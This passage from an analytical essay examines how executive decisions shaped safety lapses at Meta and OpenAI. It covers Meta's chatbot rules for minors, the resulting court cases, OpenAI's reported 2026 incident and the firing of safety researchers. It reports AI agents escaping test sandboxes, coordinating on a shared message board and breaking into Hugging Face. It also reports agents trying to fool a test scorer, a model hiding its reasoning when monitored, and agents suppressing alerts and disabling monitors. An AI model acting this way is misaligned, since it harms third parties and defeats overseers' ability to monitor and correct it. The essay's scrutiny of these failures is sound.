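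Competition does not easily explain Meta's refusal to add parental controls. Character.AI, a much smaller company that also offered AI companions, added them in December 2024, which shows that they were feasible. But it did so after a lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents, so its example does not show that a company would have chosen them without outside pressure.

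### Weakening a rule and leaving it unenforced

A leader can undermine safety by weakening a rule or by letting staff ignore a strict one. An outsider can discover that staff are ignoring a rule by comparing what they do with its text, but this check doesn't reveal a problem when the rule itself is weak. Someone who had checked Meta's chatbots against the content standards in July 2025 would have had to pass a romantic conversation with a child. To find the fault, they would have needed to compare the chatbots' behavior with something else, such as Meta's public promises or the limits that its safety staff had proposed.

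Responsibility also depends on how strict the rule is. When staff disregard a strict rule, executives can blame them unless someone shows that the executives encouraged it. When staff follow a weak rule, they have done what the company asked, so whoever approved the rule is responsible.

Zuckerberg reportedly rejected limits that others had suggested, which weakened the rules before they were adopted. This is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because a finished policy doesn't show what the stricter draft contained. However, the reported messages are about companions and parental controls, and they don't show that he approved or even saw the passage about romantic conversations in the standards.

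Meta's reply to Reuters makes the case less clear-cut. If the passage broke the company's broader policies, Meta had a strict general rule but lax working instructions. The two documents would then be decoupled, and the stricter one would have had little effect on the people who trained the chatbots.

There is also evidence that chatbots broke the rules Meta did have. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time. This was the worst result, and testers try to provoke failures, often in unreleased versions, so the figure is not an estimate of how often children received such answers. The tests do suggest that stricter wording alone might not have been enough.

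### The verdict in New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the disclosed messages about chatbots existed. The state alleged that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). It also sued Zuckerberg, but in May 2024 a judge granted his request to be dropped from the case (Fortune, 2024), so the later rulings don't hold him personally liable.

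In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026). In the court's August 6 judgment, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning that they harmed the public at large, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million.

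According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the judge also ordered Meta to bar New Mexico users under 18 from romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from prompting the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. He noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended.

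These restrictions cover only New Mexico and may not take effect soon, because Meta has no deadline for introducing them and has said it will appeal, PBS News reported. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026). Meta could suspend the order's five-year term during the appeal by posting a bond.

### What the $17 billion settlement covers

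A separate lawsuit by other states went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and was settled eight days later. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The California Attorney General's Office announced the settlement in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) on behalf of 51 attorneys general, not including New Mexico's.

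The settlement was announced as needing court approval, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day. PPC Land (2026) added up the payments in the settlement's exhibits and found that Meta must pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years, depending largely on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under similar limits on teenagers' use. Meta gave a figure of about $18 billion.

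The settlement does not cover chatbots. The main terms California listed include time limits, overnight blocks, age checks and a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, but none addresses what a chatbot may discuss with a minor. Torrez confirmed the omission to Gioino (2026) in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* and said he had hoped a national agreement would include New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot interactions.

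| | New Mexico judgment | Settlement with other states |
|---|---|---|
| How it came about | A judge's ruling after trial | An agreement that a judge signed |
| Money | $567 million, plus the jury's $375 million | $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion |
| Romantic chats between minors and chatbots | Banned | No ban |
| Check on compliance | Meta's own reports, twice a year | An independent auditor for five years |
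| Meta's position | Will appeal | Agreed to the terms but denies liability |

New Mexico had also asked for an independent monitor. Biedscheid refused, partly because the state wanted the monitor to decide which harms to measure and how much of each was acceptable. New Mexico must therefore start from Meta's own account of its compliance with the chatbot ban. The states that obtained an independent auditor have no such ban for the auditor to check.

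The settlement prohibits Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. That could discourage the company from promising more than it does, but it doesn't require a strict rule, because Meta can also comply by promising less.

Other states may still take up the subject. The settlement preserves claims from investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, identified in a letter, but PPC Land notes that the letter is not attached to the agreement. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

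### How the messages became public

An outsider could not have learned from Meta's published policies or the content standards that staff had asked for parental controls and that someone had refused in Zuckerberg's name. The state learned this from messages it obtained through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records and testimony from the other. If a company objects, a judge decides whether it must comply. Much of what a company hands over stays confidential unless someone uses it in court.

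By August 2025, when Reuters published the content standards, the two sides in the California lawsuit had finished exchanging documents, but New Mexico was still collecting records for its own lawsuit, according to Axios (2025). This may be one reason chatbots became part of only the New Mexico case.

New Mexico alleged in two motions that Meta had refused to hand over all its internal chatbot records, and Meta contended that the records were not relevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that the state won at a hearing on November 7. The messages became public less than three months later.

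The exchange about parental controls became public 22 months after it took place. A teenager who had just turned 16 when the employee wrote that message would have been almost 18 by then.

Discovery has other weaknesses as a check on executives. It requires a lawsuit, and a judge must accept that the records are relevant. It recovers only what people wrote down or will testify about. The side that files the documents also chooses them, so Meta's complaint about cherry-picking deserves some weight. But Meta holds the full record and could have filed messages that made Zuckerberg's decisions look better. Discovery can still reach private exchanges between executives and staff that companies rarely publish. California's suit against OpenAI could produce similar records.

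After its content standards leaked, Meta removed the passages on romance with children in the same month that Reuters asked about them. Parental controls took longer. Around the time of the January 2026 filing, Meta temporarily blocked teenagers worldwide from its AI characters while it rebuilt the feature to include parental controls, according to Particle's *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*. The filing may have had little to do with the block, because Meta had been under pressure from the press and Congress since August and a trial was about to begin. Still, blocking teenagers from a product is a more drastic step than adding the parental controls that staff had asked for in 2024.

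## OpenAI's warnings before the July 2026 cyberattack

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. Months later, in July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

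The reporters viewed messages in which the employees described their concerns. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the employees, in the text that Business Standard (2026) carried. They spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. But outside security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of other flaws, including some that let them read employees' internal communications.

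If the account is accurate, the executives' reply was a clear leadership signal. It also resembles the GPT-4o launch two years earlier, when testers had to work to a date that OpenAI's leaders had already set.

### From the first messages to the attack

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26, a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company tests models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside them. During training runs in May, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared service that supplied them with software. Some then used the same service to reach the internet without permission.

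OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet when they shouldn't have.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 4 and 5:** Heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline.
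- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after blocking the known weaknesses.
- **July 8:** Agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **July 19 and 20:** After another alert, OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the attack.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The immediate harm was limited, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

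Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test.

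OpenAI says that leaders responsible for detecting and responding to security incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Its two accounts differ slightly on how serious a failure this was. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but at one point in the blog post it wrote that they "should have".

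### What OpenAI promised and what was in place

OpenAI's main tool for catching misbehaving agents is chain-of-thought monitoring. Software reads a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags signs of cheating, deception or unauthorized access. In a July post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so testing had to be combined with "close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause".

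| Safeguard | What OpenAI said or intended | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Sandboxes with controlled network access | Agents could reach a shared service that was itself connected to the internet |
| Isolation from other agents | Most agents work separately | Agents had shared credentials for that service and could leave messages there |
| Monitoring | Close monitoring alongside testing | Monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack |
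| Incident response | An AI Safety Incident Response Plan | One team saw warning signs in May, but leaders handling the July outage did not understand them |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the monitoring had gaps. The company had concentrated on large training runs and its own staff's use of advanced models, which it considered the riskiest activities. The gaps may therefore reflect a misjudgment of risk rather than indifference. But if the Times' account is right, two employees had told executives about the mistake.

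*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate three-week review that looked for ways agents could disable or evade the monitoring system. The review covered the system as it stood up to July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and found several new vulnerabilities. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that one of them could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

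The review also estimated how much of the agents' work was eligible for monitoring. Cross reports that the figure was 99.2% for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For other internal agents running on OpenAI's stronger models through one of its main interfaces, it was roughly 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty. Even with figures this high, a company can miss the dangerous agents. OpenAI's monitors were not watching the agents in the July tests, which the company was deliberately asking to break into software.

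### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, the state's law on AI safety frameworks. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

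No trial has tested California's allegations. The state makes them "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it believes they are true but may not have direct knowledge of them.

California calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, the state infers this culture mostly from OpenAI's conduct, including its decision to keep testing despite signs that agents had escaped. That conduct is consistent with the state's theory, but also with staff having misread an unfamiliar kind of incident.

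The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the opening paragraphs of its complaint don't say which ones. The monitoring policy may never have covered the tests in question. If so, staff who left the tests unmonitored didn't violate it, and the problem was a weak rule, as with Meta's content standards. Staff are more likely to have breached the incident response plan, since they had seen the message board weeks before the attack, but establishing a breach would mean comparing what they did with what the plan required.

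California also says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. A false assurance could support a claim of deception even if OpenAI broke no internal rule.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, over what period it counted, and how it defined a loss of control, which could range from an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into another company. The state describes some serious incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also run a message board on a German wiki.

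California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after the attack and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

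Companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires, and less than seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit. However, OpenAI had already given Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents' work. It could evidently share detailed records quickly with researchers it had invited, though giving such records to a prosecutor carries more legal risk.

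California and OpenAI also disagree on how the company learned of the problem. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that its own security tool flagged the problem on July 19 and that it told Hugging Face about the connection the next day. Neither account shows that OpenAI lacked earlier warning, because the June 27 alert had already led its staff to the message board.

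OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

### What OpenAI gave up in August

Some of OpenAI's decisions that summer suggest that its leaders were sometimes willing to sacrifice speed. On August 18, OpenAI said in its statement on pacing that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, and was still on hold on August 26.

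OpenAI also required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring system now pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

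On August 7, OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. A company that cared only about its launch schedule would have had a reason to rate the model lower.

In its July post, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused internal use of another model after monitoring revealed unwanted behavior. That pause is better evidence of the company's earlier priorities than the August pause, because by August OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed and had faced questions from officials.

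OpenAI delayed Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but launched it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 determination. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had called the model "less monitorable" and had seen signs that it hid its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. The senator accused the company of putting performance and profit first. OpenAI could fully follow its new monitoring rule and still learn less about Astra than about its earlier models.

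Two other decisions are open to interpretation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. A rewrite could strengthen the rules or loosen them just as models reach the highest threshold. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team in late July. The company denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

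### Whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack

OpenAI says that if the monitoring system it had in August had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate seems to support the two employees, but it doesn't show how well an earlier version would have worked if executives had agreed to their request, because by August OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

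Monitoring also depends on how people respond to alerts. On June 27, staff received an alert, correctly linked it to agents using a message board, and let the test continue. They might have responded the same way to an extra alert in July. But the monitors read the agents' reasoning, in which some agents openly described their actions as unauthorized. That might have alarmed staff more than unusual network traffic did.

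OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off some other safeguards. It wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, which the safeguards in its products are partly meant to restrain. The company later found that adding the software and instructions from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. But the same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads an agent's work can leave its abilities unchanged. OpenAI could have monitored these tests and still measured the models' full ability.

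Problems with the test and the training also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. A slower schedule might have given staff more time to find these faults, but there is no public evidence that haste caused them.

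Security specialists disagree about how avoidable the escape was. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls it an ordinary failure of isolation, because OpenAI let every agent reach a shared service with network access, although engineers have known for decades to expect attackers to get out of a sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both could be right, since standard precautions might have blocked this attack without stopping the next one. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

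### What the executives' reply can explain

The executives' reported reply came before the attack, so the case passes the first of the four tests. But the employees had written to complain about the monitoring gap, so the reply can't have created it, though it may have prolonged it.

The case also passes the second test, because compliance would have been burdensome. If monitoring's computing demands were then anywhere near the 20% that OpenAI now estimates, executives who declined to extend it saved a lot of computing power as well as time.

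The third test is whether practice differed under different leaders with similar rules. Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing before release. The failures may have differed in severity, and it isn't known whether employees at those companies had also warned executives. Still, similar failures at three companies with different leaders suggest that something besides the attitudes of OpenAI's executives contributed, such as competition or a shared underestimate of the models' abilities.

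OpenAI's practice changed sharply between early July and mid-August, and the company didn't mention any change of leadership in its accounts of the response. The attack and the evidence about Astra are more likely causes than new leadership. This suggests that the same executives can enforce much stricter safeguards once they see the danger or face enough outside pressure.

The deadline is also an imperfect explanation because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. No launch date for that model could have hurried its tests. The executives' message could still have mattered if it taught staff generally not to slow testing for security. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was in the same tests.

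The public evidence makes it plausible that the tests went unmonitored because of the reply, and monitoring would have given OpenAI a better chance of stopping the attack. The evidence that the reply caused the attack is weaker, because poor isolation, impossible tasks and the decision to continue on June 27 also contributed.

That decision and the restart on July 7 are the most likely points where pressure from executives could have affected the outcome. Leadership would explain much more of the case if staff believed that stopping a test would anger their superiors than if they simply thought the agents were harmless. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasoning, and Mowshowitz criticized this omission in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

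## OpenAI's treatment of safety staff who dissent

If OpenAI's staff were afraid to stop a test in July 2026, it may have been because of what had happened to colleagues who objected earlier. Later, in autumn 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

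### How one case affects other employees

An employee who reports a safety problem takes the risk alone but shares the benefit of fixing it with everyone. Most employees have rarely seen anyone make a serious complaint, so a single case can greatly change how risky they think it is. When Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, most recalled keeping a concern from a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would think badly of them.

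A moderate change in each person's willingness to report can greatly change the chance that a company learns of a problem. Suppose four engineers notice the same fault, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 6%. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 20%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 41%.

Outsiders can't easily see this. As at Boeing, a fall in reports could mean that there are fewer problems or that staff are more afraid to report them. Public criticism is also a poor guide, because much of it comes from people who have already left.

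### The computing promise and the exit agreements

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

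Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that he agreed OpenAI had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it.

Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About six people familiar with its work told him that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. But the promise set no amount for any particular year, and OpenAI could argue that safety research elsewhere in the company counted toward it. The share buyback plans that Westphal and Zajac studied had no schedule either.

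In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth. Those who signed were also barred from mentioning that the agreements existed. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox later published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork. It also released most former employees from the ban and said it would not cancel their shares.

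Safety staff kept leaving, and by August 2024 nearly half of those working on the long-term dangers of AI had gone, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the exit agreement (Fortune, 2024). According to an earlier commentary in Fortune (2024), Altman's part in the departures was unclear, but it was hard to believe that the tone he set had nothing to do with them. That suspicion is reasonable, though rival companies were also offering these researchers similar work.

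Former employees seem to have become freer to criticize OpenAI. In February 2026, for example, research scientist Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay that objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in about a week. But the 2024 change did little for people who wanted to object and keep their jobs.

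### Three dismissals and two sets of reasons

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on October 1, 2026. OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three groups that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. They gave their own accounts in the letter and added details on X.

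| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, technical contact for METR in the attack investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | What he told METR, and which rule it broke, if any |
| Jasmine Wang, who helped lead work on formal arguments that a model is safe | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Whether OpenAI accepts that it was an accident |
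| Mikita Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | The letter mentions none | He discussed this work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | What he shared, and with whom |

OpenAI told reporters it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC. The company did not directly answer questions about which policies the three fired researchers had broken, and it did not explain how it protects employees who raise safety concerns.

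On October 9, OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But Balesni wrote that the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader praised the three researchers' work and accepted their recommendations to keep outside safety auditors inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion with outside safety groups. Neither side disputes that Korbak's work involved METR.

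OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies", but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Unclear rules could help explain Korbak's conduct, and perhaps Balesni's, but they have little bearing on access to an executive's email.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers say they acted within the "working norms of the time", which may have differed from the written rules. OpenAI may have had a strict confidentiality policy that safety staff applied loosely with their managers' knowledge, which would be an example of decoupling. In that case, enforcing the written policy without warning would have caught people who thought they were behaving normally. OpenAI's case would be stronger if the managers had not known.

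In the letter, the three also respond to rumors. In early September, The Information published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumor about a shared memo meant for the board, but say OpenAI never asked them about it.

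OpenAI may have good reasons to say so little. Employers often avoid describing a former employee's misconduct because of privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, and describing a leak can reveal more of what leaked. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he argued that the kind of information that could justify such a damaging step mattered a great deal, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little.

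### Praise for the earlier culture

Korbak and colleagues wrote affectionately about the OpenAI they had known. They said they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organizations. They counted its work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. They had just lost their jobs and had little reason to flatter OpenAI, so their account is fairly good evidence that some safety staff felt able to speak up before October.

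This can be consistent with the account of the two employees who said executives dismissed their warnings about monitoring, because a company can let people object without acting on what they say.

All three researchers had posted on X in September about safety or about slowing the development of the most advanced models. Wang says she coined the term "pacing" for such a slowdown, which 394 OpenAI employees supported in a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. If OpenAI had wanted to punish everyone who held this view, it would have had to dismiss hundreds of people, so the petition counts against the simplest version of the researchers' suspicion. OpenAI could still have treated a few prominent critics more harshly than other staff for the same breach.

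### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the dismissals broke, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

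His main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

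Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the employee said he left instead of pressing for change from within because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. The dismissed researchers describe a different reason for silence. Staff who don't fear retaliation may still fail to object because they are preparing the next launch, and a policy against retaliation would not give them more time.

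OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage". He said it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, and is strengthening security, real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI's August pause in training came after the attack, so it fits Robinson's description of a company that improves its safeguards after something goes wrong.

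Robinson is better placed than most critics to compare OpenAI's policy with its practice because he worked on both the framework and the launch reports, but the published quotations include no example of a test OpenAI skipped or a rule it broke. TechCrunch also did not report any connection between his resignation and the dismissals. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside the company, which suggests that he did not expect better leadership alone to be enough.

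### Signs of a chilling effect

The most direct evidence that the dismissals frightened other employees comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Wang as telling those still there, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three dismissed employees presumably still talk to former colleagues, so they may know how those colleagues feel. But they are defending their reputations, and their warning could itself make people more nervous.

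How OpenAI carried out the dismissals may also have mattered. Korbak says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, that nobody gave him the reason in writing, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. Companies often remove people this way when they are worried about confidential data, but it would still have alarmed a colleague who didn't know what Korbak had done.

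At the end of October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter shows that the dismissals worried politicians, but not that employees went quiet. The petition was already public when the three wrote their own letter, so it is better evidence of what staff were willing to do before the dismissals than after them.

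Robinson's essay doesn't show that employees still felt safe, because he had already resigned. Forlini reported that people inside OpenAI were still debating the dismissals a week after they became public, which is slightly better evidence that staff had not gone completely silent. But joining an argument that many colleagues are already having is probably less risky than calling an outside evaluator alone.

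A chilling effect would be hardest to see in employees' contact with outside evaluators. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If employees begin to give evaluators only what a lawyer has approved, the evaluators may not know what they are missing. An anonymous survey of whether staff would report a serious problem, and to whom, would be more informative than public statements from either side, but OpenAI would need results from before October for comparison.

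### Whether sound reasons prevent a chilling effect

A dismissal can discourage other employees even if the company had the right to make it. Suppose Korbak gave METR documents he knew he was not allowed to share. Executives who saw the evidence would regard the dismissal as ordinary discipline. Colleagues who knew only that a researcher had lost his job over his contact with METR could reasonably decide to avoid METR. The executives would have sent a leadership signal they didn't intend.

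OpenAI could reduce this effect by saying which kinds of disclosure led to the dismissals, without publishing the details, so that employees who had done nothing similar could stop worrying. The three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Doing so would help regardless of whose account of past events is correct, and according to the memo, OpenAI supports their recommendations.

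The memo's assurance that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" is less useful, because an employer who retaliated would probably say the same thing. It gives employees who already doubt the company little reason to change their minds. Promoting someone who had embarrassed the company by reporting a problem would be more persuasive.

Tolerating leaks can also reduce what a company shares with outside evaluators. They need confidential material, and executives will be reluctant to provide it if they think staff ignore confidentiality rules. Some leaked details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Enforcing a confidentiality policy therefore doesn't by itself show that leaders care little about safety.

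### Applying the four tests

The 2026 dismissals fail the first test, that the signal came before the lapse. They came after the Hugging Face attack, so they cannot have caused the failures that led to it. Leike's departure and the exit agreements came earlier, and staff could have learned from them that objecting was futile or expensive. But there is no public evidence that anyone who handled the June and July alerts had them in mind, and many of those employees may have joined OpenAI since 2024.

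The computing promise best meets the second test, because a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have been a lot to give up when the company could have used it for products. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI's leaders were unwilling to give it up. Tolerating dissent has less obvious drawbacks, such as embarrassment, leaks and delay.

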